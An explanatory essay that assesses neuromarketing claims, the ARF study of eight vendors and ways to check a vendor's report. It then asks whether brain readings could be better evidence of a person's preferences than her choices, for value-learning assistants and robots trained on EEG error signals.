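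The Coke experiment shows that the label matters, but it doesn't establish the popular interpretation that memories of Coke's advertising overrode people's sense of taste. The hippocampus is active in many situations, so its activity can't show that people were remembering advertisements, let alone that those memories changed their preference. Researchers could test that interpretation by teaching people different associations with an unfamiliar brand, then checking whether hippocampal activity predicts how far each person's preference shifts. The experiment is also weak evidence that a scan can forecast sales, because the researchers already knew which drink people preferred and were looking for brain activity that matched.

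In 2007, the New York Times published an article by the neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni and others, including members of a company that sold brain-scanning research. They had scanned 20 swing voters while the voters looked at presidential candidates. Voters who had rated Hillary Clinton unfavourably showed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, and the article suggested that they were struggling with unacknowledged impulses to like her. Seventeen neuroscientists replied in a letter that nobody can tell what a person is feeling just from activity in one region, because each region takes part in many mental states.

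The anterior cingulate may well be active when people feel torn, but it is also active when they are in pain or doing something difficult. The researchers could have tested their claim about Clinton by following a larger group of voters until the election and checking whether those with more cingulate activity were more likely to change their minds. They would also have needed to show that the scans predicted this better than asking voters how sure they were.

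The fourth claim came from Martin Lindstrom, a marketing consultant whose book *Buyology* (2008) drew on a three-year neuromarketing study. In a 2011 New York Times article, he wrote that people love their iPhones. He cited as evidence that the sound and sight of a ringing iPhone activated the insula, which he associated with love and compassion. Poldrack and 44 other scientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies.

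That figure limits how much the scans could have shown. Suppose the insula were active every time someone felt love, and a third of the time otherwise. The Bayes factor would be 3, so insula activity would raise a 10% prior chance that people love their phones to only 25%. The true factor is probably lower, since love is unlikely to activate the insula every time. The insula might also have responded to the urge to answer the phone. To support his claim, Lindstrom would have needed a decoder that could distinguish love from urgency, craving and alarm in people it wasn't trained on, and that classified their response to the phone as love.

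### Eight companies test the same advertisements

In 2010, the ARF asked the eight companies in the table to test the same eight television commercials. According to Research Live's *Duane Varan on standards for neuromarketing*, the project followed a talk on behalf of Disney. Many neuromarketing companies had approached Disney, which refused to use measures it didn't consider properly validated. Varan, who worked for a Disney research laboratory, helped the ARF recruit independent scientists to review the companies' work. Poldrack was one of the reviewers.

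According to Stipp and Woodard, the reviewers complained that some companies combined measures into a single score without validating the combination or explaining how they did it. They also complained that several companies withheld information the reviewers wanted, even though everyone had signed a confidentiality agreement. Companies defended their small samples by arguing that people's brains respond alike and that they took many measurements from each person. The reviewers replied that people vary, and that taking more measurements from the same few people doesn't make up for a small sample.

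The reviewers were also sceptical of claims about individual scenes. EEG can record changes within milliseconds, but a viewer may still be reacting to the previous scene or anticipating the next one. The reviewers recommended testing a commercial with and without the scene, which few companies did.

In 2015, Varan, Lang and colleagues compared the companies' results in *How Reliable Are Neuromarketers' Measures of Advertising Effectiveness* and concluded that there was "no common truth" among them. Ramsøy writes that the companies' measures of engagement had "little to no correlation" with one another. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's summary of the article, the companies revealed too little about their methods for anyone to work out why their results differed.

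Ramsøy compares the companies to thermometers that give different readings in the same glass of water, which means that at least one is broken. But the companies tested different people in different places, so they weren't measuring quite the same thing. Eight commercials are also too few to estimate a correlation well. If two companies' scores had a correlation of zero across the eight, the 95% interval would run from about −0.7 to 0.7. Even if both companies measured exactly the same thing, scores with a reliability of 0.5 would have an expected correlation of 0.5.

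Some of the disagreement was also about terminology. Stipp and Woodard report that, when sponsors questioned the companies in person, they found that most of the apparent differences came from using similar terms for different responses. Varan and colleagues reach a much harsher conclusion. The two accounts aren't independent, because three of the four senior reviewers in the ARF project co-wrote the later article. Both sides also had commercial interests. Advertisers, television networks and advertising agencies sponsored the ARF project, and some of the later article's co-authors owned neuromarketing companies.

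Whether the companies' scores disagreed because they were noisy or because they measured different things, a buyer could have received different advice about the same commercial by hiring another company. Spanish advertising professionals interviewed for *The Application of Neuromarketing Techniques in the Spanish Advertising Industry* also complained of a confusing array of indicators, names and methods. According to WARC, a marketing information service, Varan and colleagues want companies to compete as pollsters do, "on the quality of their data, not the uniqueness of their measures".

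### The companies' defence

Companies in the ARF project said that their conclusions correlated well with their clients' measures of success. This may be true, and a company with hundreds of past projects could have better evidence than a university laboratory with thirty volunteers. But a company that chooses which projects to report can leave out the failures, and clients may not tell it about advertisements that flopped. The reviewers wanted published evidence, including evidence that the measures gave the same result when repeated.

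Nielsen, a large market-research company, reported in *Reliability and predictive validity in consumer neuroscience* (2015) that EEG results from small samples can be stable with proper experimental control, and that new samples reproduced them with high reliability. This addresses one of the reviewers' main concerns, although the evidence comes from a company that sells the method. In *How Reliable Are EEG Metrics in Ad Testing*, Nagel describes a 2024 study in which outside researchers tested six EEG measures with 116 people and 13 commercials. Ramsøy cites this study as evidence that the industry's measures have proved less reliable than it assumes.

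Another defence is that a prediction can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. Ramsøy points out that online recommendation systems predict clicks without a theory of what users are thinking. A decoder used only as a marker could work the same way. But a company relying on this defence has to give up the psychological labels. If it has shown only that a signal predicts sales, it can't tell a client to simplify a commercial because viewers found it "cognitively demanding". It also needs to show that the signal predicts sales of products that weren't used to develop the prediction.

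There is some evidence that neuromarketing methods improve advertisement testing. Venkatraman and colleagues compared six methods and found that fMRI improved on traditional measures, but few companies sell fMRI. *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements* used cheaper methods, recording EEG and eye movements from 26 people who looked at ten banner advertisements for a food retailer. Five measures combined explained how long people later spent on the retailer's website better than any single measure did.

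That result is weaker than it sounds, because the model may be overfitted. With ten advertisements, five columns of random numbers would explain about 56% of the variation on average. The combination might still be useful, but the researchers would have to test it by predicting the results of new banners. Most of the market forecasts in the previous section need the same test.

Stipp and Woodard make a more modest case for neuromarketing. They recommend it early in the creative process, alongside interviews and established methods, to look for problems and opportunities. This is reasonable, because a mistaken hunch does little damage if the company tests it before acting on it. But $60,000 is hard to justify for a hunch when a few interviews might produce one just as good.

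### What companies would now have to show

Nielsen bought two of the best-known neuromarketing companies, NeuroFocus in 2011 and Innerscope in 2015. NeuroFocus, an EEG company founded in Berkeley in 2005, wasn't among the eight companies in the ARF project, so buyers can't use that project to judge its methods.

Ramsøy argues that companies have been building AI systems on measures nobody has properly checked, and proposes five stages for developing them. He works for Neurons, a Danish neuromarketing company, as well as the International Center for Applied Neuroscience in Denmark and IULM, a university in Milan. He acknowledges this commercial interest and says the standards should apply to his company too.

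| Stage | What the company should show | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing measures | A reason to expect the signal to predict the behaviour, with evidence from several independent groups | Support from a single study that nobody has repeated |
| Checking each measure | It follows the intended state, doesn't follow others, and gives similar results when repeated | Test-retest reliability (ICC) below 0.75 |
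| Separating real advertisements | Scores differ between ordinary commercials in a way that matches their success | Scores fill less than about 20% of the scale, or over half of their variation is noise |
| Building the model | Accurate predictions for cases it wasn't trained on, compared with a simple alternative | Data from the same person or advertisement in both training and test sets |
| Maintaining it | Regular checks against new sales or other outcomes | Accuracy falls as advertising changes |

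The third stage is the most useful addition to ordinary scientific checks. A measure that easily distinguishes a funeral from a wedding may fail to distinguish two professional commercials for the same shampoo.

In the fourth stage, companies must match their tests to their claims, which can require holding out more than people and products from training. A model tested on new advertisements from the same brands may have learned to recognise the brands. A company that claims its model works for any product in any country has to test it on whole product categories and countries that were held out. Ramsøy thinks companies can keep their formulas secret but should disclose what kind of model they use, what goes into it, what outcome they trained it to predict and how well it did on outside data.

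He also warns against misreading low test-retest reliability. Someone watching a commercial a second time may be less surprised by it, so her response can change even if the equipment works perfectly. He suggests using two similar commercials instead of showing the same one twice.

These standards would be a considerable improvement, but the numerical thresholds are provisional, and Ramsøy accepts that nobody has tested whether following the five stages produces better predictions. His illustrations of model accuracy come from unpublished company data, though he doesn't present them as evidence. The paper also wrongly says that Berns and Moore's study of song sales predicted box-office revenue, and that the study of calls to a quit-smoking line predicted how widely people share online content. A buyer should therefore look up the studies a company cites, even when the company argues for higher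 standards.

### Checking a vendor's report

Suppose a pretzel company has made two 30-second commercials, A and B, and pays a neuromarketing company to compare them. The vendor shows both to 24 people wearing EEG headsets. It reports "desire" scores of 71 out of 100 for A and 64 for B, and recommends A. It attributes A's higher score to a close-up of the pretzels at 22 seconds, and says its score predicted the success of 60 earlier commercials with 87% accuracy. These figures are invented, but the pretzel company could check a real report in the same way.

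1. Replace the name of the score with what the vendor measured. Here, "desire" turns out to be frontal asymmetry, so the result is that A produced more of a certain pattern in viewers' EEG. The vendor needs evidence that this pattern follows desire when people watch commercials. Ramsøy describes a small study of his own in which the usual alpha-band asymmetry wasn't significantly related to willingness to pay, although asymmetry in a faster rhythm was.

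2. Work out whether the difference could be noise. The vendor supplies each viewer's scores, and the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of 20 points across viewers. The standard error is 20/√24, or about 4.1, so the 95% interval for the seven-point difference runs from about −1.4 to 15.4. B could be slightly better. If the true difference is seven points, the vendor needs about 66 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

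3. See how the scores vary across other commercials. The 60 earlier ones scored between 58 and 76, which is only 18% of the scale. Their standard deviation was 4, and each score had a standard error of about 3. Noise therefore accounts for about 9/16 of the variance, leaving 44% for real differences between commercials. Both figures fall short of Ramsøy's provisional thresholds.

4. Recalculate the accuracy using only new cases. The vendor classified 52 of the 60 commercials correctly, but it had used 40 of them to build its model. It got 37 of those right, and 15 of the 20 new ones. Of the new ones, 16 had succeeded, so predicting success every time would have been right 80% of the time, compared with the vendor's 75%. The vendor predicted success for 14 of the 16 successes and three of the four failures, which gives a Bayes factor of (14/16)/(3/4), or about 1.17. If half of the pretzel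 company's commercials succeed, a favourable prediction raises the chance to 54%. With only four failures, even this small gain is very uncertain.

5. Treat explanations of individual moments as ideas to test. If the vendor compared the commercials second by second, it made 30 comparisons. At a 5% threshold, one or two would be significant by chance on average. To find out whether the close-up helps, the vendor should compare A with an otherwise identical version that leaves it out.

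6. Compare the service with a cheaper way to make the same decision. The pretzel company could show each commercial online to 20,000 randomly chosen people and count how many click through to its shop. If the true rates are 2.0% and 2.4%, this test has about a 78% chance of detecting the difference. Clicks aren't sales, but they are real behaviour by potential customers, and nobody has to decide what "desire" means.

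These figures don't justify choosing A for its desire score. The pretzel company could run the online test with three versions: A, B and A without the close-up.

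## Could a brain reading be better evidence of preference than choices?

A pretzel company only needs to know what people will buy, but a shopping assistant or household robot that acts for one person has to infer what that person values, usually from her behaviour. An artificial system that infers a person's values from evidence about them is called a value learner. People choose badly when they are tired, misinformed or acting out of habit, so a value learner that treats every choice as evidence of what they value will copy their mistakes. A brain recording could correct these mistakes if it showed what someone valued regardless of what she did.

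Brain data could add information to a record of choices. They could also be better evidence of preference than choices, in which case a value learner should believe the brain reading when the two disagree. These are separate claims, and a decoder that predicts choices better than chance does not establish either one.

### One choice against several readings

Suppose a value learner already knows some of our volunteer's choices and then receives a brain reading. Bayes' theorem gives:

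odds after the reading = odds given the choices × P(reading | prefers chocolate, choices) / P(reading | prefers pretzels, choices)

The fraction is a Bayes factor like Poldrack's, except that both probabilities are conditional on her choices. Brain data add information only if this factor differs from 1 for some readings. A decoder that detected her finger preparing to press a button could predict her choice almost perfectly, but the factor would be 1, because the learner already knows which button she pressed.

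Suppose that a single choice matches her true preference 90% of the time and a brain reading matches it 68% of the time, the accuracy Smith and colleagues reported for the people whose snack choices they could predict. Suppose also that the reading's errors are independent of her errors in choosing. The Bayes factor is then 0.9/0.1, or 9, for the choice and 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1, for the reading. Independent factors multiply, so it takes about three readings to provide as much evidence as one choice. If a reading is only 60% accurate, its factor is 1.5 and it takes more than five.

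| Evidence, starting from even odds | Bayes factor for chocolate | Probability that she prefers chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| One reading for chocolate | 2.1 | 68% |
| One choice of chocolate | 9 | 90% |
| Choice of chocolate, reading agrees | 19 | 95% |
| Choice of chocolate, reading disagrees | 4.2 | 81% |
| Choice of chocolate, three readings disagree | 0.94 | 48% |

The reading moves the probability up to 95% or down to 81%, but the learner should give her the chocolate either way. Its answer would change only after three readings in a row against her choice, and then only barely. With three eleven-second showings of each snack, as in the snack experiment, one reading of a pair takes 66 seconds in the scanner. Repeated readings are also unlikely to be independent, because a decoder that responds to the wrapper will make the same mistake each time.

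The assumed figure of 90% is plausible. In the data that Webb and colleagues reanalysed, people changed 9.3% of their choices when they faced the same pair again. From this, we calculate that a single choice matched the person's usual choice 91% to 95% of the time. The figure is 91% if all the changes came from pairs between which people were indifferent, and 95% if every pair was equally difficult. These figures measure consistency, so they don't account for mistakes that a person makes every time.

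### What a decoder's accuracy leaves open

The 68% in the snack experiment measured agreement with people's choices, and the illustration treated it as agreement with their true preferences. The two can differ in either direction. If choices are right 90% of the time, and a decoder is right with probability q and makes unrelated errors, then:

agreement with choices = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

If the decoder agrees with people's choices 68% of the time, it identifies their true preference 72.5% of the time (q = 72.5%). Its accuracy is higher than its agreement with choices because some of its apparent errors are cases where the person chose the option they liked less. Each reading has a Bayes factor of about 2.6, and one choice provides as much evidence as a little over two readings.

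Alternatively, the decoder may detect something, such as a habit, that leads to the choice whether or not the choice is right. It would then match 68% of the right choices and 68% of the wrong ones, so it would match her true preference only 64.4% of the time (0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.32). Once the learner knew what she chose, the decoder would add no information about her preference. Both decoders have the same published accuracy, so that figure can't show whether brain data add information about her preference beyond what her choice provides.

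Readings from even the more useful of these decoders shouldn't override her choices. In 100 choices, ten are wrong, and the decoder's reading differs from her choice in about seven of those. It also differs in about 25 of the 90 right ones. A learner that always followed the brain reading would correct about seven mistakes and introduce about 25.

The reading could be better evidence than the choice in some circumstances, such as if the volunteer is exhausted and chooses correctly only 60% of the time, while the reading is right 72.5% of the time. But exhaustion may also affect the reading, so researchers would have to measure its accuracy in tired people.

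### Can a decoder outdo the choices it learned from?

Researchers train decoders on choices, so using a decoder to correct those choices may seem circular. Whether it is circular depends on what kind of mistakes people make.

Suppose the volunteer's hand slips on a random 10% of her choices. Because these errors are random, they largely cancel out with enough training data. If her brain activity tracked value perfectly, the decoder could learn to identify the snack she prefers every time. It would still score only 90% against her choices, because the other 10% were slips. A decoder can therefore be more accurate than the data it learned from. Current decoders are far from this, since they score 60 to 70%, well below the ceiling that random slips would impose.

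Now suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs she takes a familiar brand out of habit, although she would enjoy the other snack more. Her brain probably responds to familiarity, and the decoder can learn to use that response. If it predicts all 100 choices, it will get her preference wrong in those 20 pairs. Training it on more of her choices will make its predictions more confident without correcting these errors. A decoder that got all 100 preferences right would match only 80 of her choices, so a researcher who scored both decoders against her choices would discard the one that better predicts her preferences.

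False beliefs are even harder to correct with a brain reading. If she avoids the pretzels because she wrongly thinks they contain nuts, the belief probably lowers her brain's value signal as well as changing her choice, much as a false price changed the response to wine. Even a perfect reading of how much she values the pretzels now would reflect the same mistake. Showing her the ingredients would be easier and more reliable.

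### A standard other than the choice itself

To show that a brain reading is better evidence of preference than a choice, researchers need a separate way to tell which one matches what the volunteer prefers. They could have her choose between the same snacks on several days and take the one she picks most often. This reduces the influence of slips and passing moods, but not of habits and false beliefs. They could let her taste both snacks and read the labels before choosing again, which would correct some false beliefs. Or they could offer her an exchange the next day and count a swap as a sign of regret, although she may regret a sensible choice because the bag was stale.

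A good test would combine these by taking the reading before the original choice, collecting a better-informed choice later, and checking whether the reading predicts which choices people reverse. The reading would also have to predict reversals better than simpler signs of a mistake, such as how long people hesitated and how sure they said they were. The shopping, snack and EEG experiments scored their decoders against choices or ratings, so they can't show whether any of the decoders would pass this test.

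### If preference is only what someone would choose

A reading that passed this test would do so by predicting a later choice, and some economists would say that is all it could do. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, the best-known attack on neuroeconomics, that economic models make claims about choices and none about the brain, so facts about the brain can neither confirm nor refute them. They accept that psychology may inspire better models. If preference means what someone would choose, a brain reading can't be better evidence of preference than the choice itself, though it might help predict a choice that nobody has observed.

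Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec had defended the opposite view in *Neuroeconomics: Why Economics Needs Brains* (2004). Economists once treated a firm as a black box that turned labour and capital into products, and later learned a good deal by studying the contracts inside it. Camerer and colleagues thought economists could likewise learn from looking inside the consumer's mind.

Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, takes a position between the two. He finds the comparison between minds and firms misleading because people trade with each other inside a firm, which already makes its workings part of economics, while nobody trades inside a mind. He also points out that models of the brain contain black boxes too, and asks whether good economics requires mastering string theory.

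His main argument is more precise. Let y be a person's choice, x the things economists usually measure, such as prices, taxes and income, and ω everything else that affects the choice. An economist wants to know how y depends on x in:

y = f(x, ω)

A neuroeconomist looks inside f. Circumstances produce brain activity z, and brain activity and circumstances together produce the choice:

z = Z(x, ω) and y = Y(z, x, ω)

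Suppose two theories of the brain disagree about Z and Y. If they imply the same relationship between prices and purchases, the disagreement doesn't matter to an economist studying a sales tax. If they imply different relationships, the economist can test them with data on prices and purchases without scanning anyone.

Bernheim accepts that this holds only if the right choice data exist, and they are sometimes missing and rarely ideal. He later worked on the snack experiment, which was meant for such cases. *How mindless is standard economics really?* replies to Gul and Pesendorfer that economists already use evidence other than choices, because their theory contains things that no choice procedure can reveal. In another reply, Padoa-Schioppa says he thinks brain data can improve psychology, which then improves economic models. Value learners could benefit in this way too. If scans show that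 people compare snacks by looking from one to the other, a designer can give the software a record of where people look, without having to scan its users.

The definition of preference doesn't determine what a value learner should do. Someone who eats chocolate every night may ask her shopping assistant every morning to stop buying it. Both are choices, and the assistant has to decide which to act on. A value learner also has more reason than an economist to care about ω. A study of average spending can treat differences between people as noise, but a value learner has to find out how its user differs from other people. It can still learn much of this from the user's past choices.

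### Behaviour fits many sets of values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that choices alone can't determine what someone values, however many a learner observes. The paper models a person as a reward function R, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns those numbers into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes.

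If the volunteer always takes chocolate over pretzels, she may like chocolate more and choose what she likes. She may also like pretzels more and choose what she dislikes, or value neither and follow a fixed rule to take chocolate. All three accounts fit her behaviour perfectly. The same trick works for any behaviour, because reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged:

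(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Here −p is the planner that, given any set of values, does what p would do given the opposite set. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the learner knows what she would do in every situation.

When two theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and argue that this doesn't help either. Reversing both the values and the planner adds very little to the program. The fixed-rule account is probably simpler than the sensible one, because it only has to describe what she does, while the sensible account also has to separate her values from her biases. A wrong guess about her values can lead to large losses. Without further assumptions, whatever a learner does, some set of values that fits her behaviour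 would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

A value learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which it can't derive from observation. A common one is that people usually choose what is better for them and that their mistakes are random. This assumption fails when the mistakes are systematic. A learner that relies on it will infer that someone who keeps eating chocolate and regretting it must love chocolate.

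Their proof concerns behaviour, so brain data could in principle rule out some accounts that behaviour leaves open. A recording that showed the volunteer comparing the two snacks would count against the fixed rule. But calling a signal "value" is a further assumption. A signal that is stronger for the snack she takes could show how much she wants it or, if she takes what she dislikes, how much she dislikes it. The second reading is absurd for snacks, but we reject it because of what we assume about people, not because of anything in the recording.

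Researchers can reasonably assume that people show what they value in easy, well-informed choices. They could then train a decoder on those choices and use it where people choose less well, such as late at night. This is probably the best answer to the charge of circularity, because the choices used to train the decoder would not be the ones it corrects. It works only if the brain signal relates to value in the same way in both settings, which researchers would have to check with one of the other standards above.

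### Neural feedback for artificial agents

In *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, a project they presented in 2022, Bucher, Yan and colleagues set out to infer preferences from prediction errors in the ventral striatum. These errors depend on what a person expected, and so on her beliefs as well as her values. Suppose a win produces an error worth $10. She may have won $50 when she expected $40, because she believed she had an 80% chance of winning, or won $20 when she expected $10, because she believed she had a 50% chance. Researchers need to know what she believed about her chances to work out how much she valued the prize.

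Bucher and colleagues planned to control those beliefs with a wheel of fortune that gradually revealed the chance of winning $25 or $50. At a random moment, people stated what chance of winning $50 they would consider as good as the gamble in front of them. In a pilot with 55 people, these answers followed the true chances closely when the prizes were the same, and were slightly pessimistic when part of the wheel was hidden. The pilot measured only behaviour, and the brain scans were still under way. The project tests whether values inferred from the striatum are consistent with those inferred from behaviour. Agreement would support the theory but wouldn't give a value learner a reason to prefer the scan.

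Rouse and colleagues also treated their decoder of monkeys' orbitofrontal activity as an artificial agent and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agent still did better than chance in a harder version of the task, where it also had to carry out a sequence of four actions that depended on the monkey's choice, as an assistant might do when buying something for its user.

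However, the monkeys' own behaviour was much better evidence. When one option was clearly larger, the monkeys chose it nearly every time, but the agent's accuracy was far below 100%. Always predicting the larger reward would have been more accurate on those trials. Rouse and colleagues could also predict choices about 300 milliseconds sooner by forecasting the neural activity, but only when the software's input included the options on the screen. The monkeys never interacted with an agent, because the researchers used existing recordings and added the action sequences afterwards. And since the agent was rewarded for matching the monkeys' choices, it was not rewarded for correcting them.

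With people, researchers have mostly used error-related potentials, which are EEG responses that occur when someone notices a mistake. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used them to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting a lemon, a cereal box and other obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability that a stretch of EEG showed an error response, and the robot received:

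reward = 1 − P(error response)

If the decoder gave a 70% probability that the person had noticed an error, the reward was 0.3. Kim combined this with rewards for events in the task, such as success or a collision. Robots trained this way did better than robots that received only occasional rewards, and about as well as robots trained on a detailed reward that engineers designed by hand. This was true even for some people whose error responses the decoder could identify only slightly better than chance.

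A weak signal can be enough here because a robot receives feedback on many movements. If 101 independent readings are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A person's choice between two snacks provides far fewer readings to average.

The experiment is weaker evidence that a robot can learn what someone wants. Kim replayed EEG from 12 people who had earlier watched a different robot, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm. Presumably the simulation determined when to replay an error response, in which case the robot could learn only what the programmer already counted as an error. The people recorded had seen a robot do something they didn't expect, so their responses may reflect surprise as well as disapproval. Someone might produce the same response when a robot finds an unexpectedly good route.

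*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports similar work with a seven-joint robot arm. Adding error responses to occasional rewards sped up learning and sometimes led to more successes, depending on how much weight the responses had in the reward. The best-performing weight sped up learning for everyone, but researchers would have to fix the weight in advance for a new user. Calibration can also be an obstacle. According to *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), many earlier systems had to adapt the decoder during use or calibrate it for each person.

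These experiments compared brain-based feedback with other reward functions. To find out whether brain data are better evidence of what a person wants, researchers would have to compare them with the person's own feedback, such as pressing a button when the robot does something wrong or saying which of two movements she prefers. Kim avoids buttons because they interrupt people and demand effort. That is a good reason to accept somewhat less accurate feedback, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy is lost.

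### What a sequence of choices can reveal

Brain data also have to be compared with better ways of analysing behaviour. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, then made 210 choices between pairs. People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. Some brain decoders have done at least as well in other experiments, so stated prices are not always a demanding benchmark.

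Zylberberg and colleagues estimated each snack's value from a person's choices in other pairs. For all but four people, these estimates predicted the remaining choices better than stated prices did. People were also more likely to repeat a choice if they saw the same pair again soon, which suggests that the values changed during the session.

To follow these changes, the researchers developed an algorithm called Reval. It starts with the stated prices. After every choice, it raises the chosen snack's value by a fixed amount and lowers the rejected snack's value by the same amount. The best-fitting amount averaged $0.18. If the volunteer prices chocolate at $2.00 and pretzels at $1.90 but then takes the pretzels, Reval lowers chocolate to $1.82, raises pretzels to $2.08, and now predicts that she prefers pretzels.

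Reval fitted the choices better when the researchers ran it through them in order than in reverse, which suggests that her values changed as she chose. If her values had stayed the same and Reval had only corrected a badly stated price, the order shouldn't have mattered. The researchers found the same effect in one other data set but not in another, where people alternated between choosing the snack they liked more and the one they liked less. The updated values also explained how long people took to decide, although the algorithm didn't use those times.

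Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people work out what a snack is worth while they deliberate, and that their state of mind carries over to later choices. Someone who has begun to crave salt, for example, will probably still crave it a few minutes later. The researchers therefore don't think that choosing a snack necessarily makes people like it more.

If so, an inconsistent choice isn't always a mistake. In the model from Webb and colleagues, people may also switch choices because their values have changed, not because they compared the options badly. They cite evidence from perception experiments that less than 10% of the variability arises after the brain has evaluated the options. If this also holds for preferences, a value learner that "corrected" inconsistent choices would often override what the person wanted at that moment.

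The experiment also included fMRI. Activity in the vmPFC followed the Reval values even after the analysis accounted for the stated prices, while the stated prices alone had no significant relationship with activity in a whole-brain analysis. The choices therefore helped the researchers interpret the brain activity. Someone designing a value learner would also need to know whether brain activity improves predictions that already use the full sequence of choices. That comparison should include decision times, since software can record them at no extra cost.

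### Where brain data have the best case

Brain data are most useful when evidence from choices is weak or missing, such as when nobody has been offered the option. Even then, a scan is useful only if it adds information that calibrated ratings don't provide.

A brain reading could also be better evidence when feedback has to be fast and frequent. Someone watching a robot arm can't press a button for every movement, but her brain produces an error response without any effort. She can still state her most important preferences beforehand, such as keeping the arm away from her face, and the robot can use the brain signal to adjust the details.

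The strongest case for using a brain reading is a person who can't act or communicate. Even a reading that is right only 60% of the time is better than a guess if there is no other evidence. If she can answer yes or no, with her eyes or through a brain–computer interface, asking her is better. If she can't, researchers have none of her choices to train a decoder on or test it against. They would have to use one trained on other people, and the whole-brain shopping decoders were right about new people only 58 to 70% of the time. A relative who remembers what she used to choose may well be a better source.
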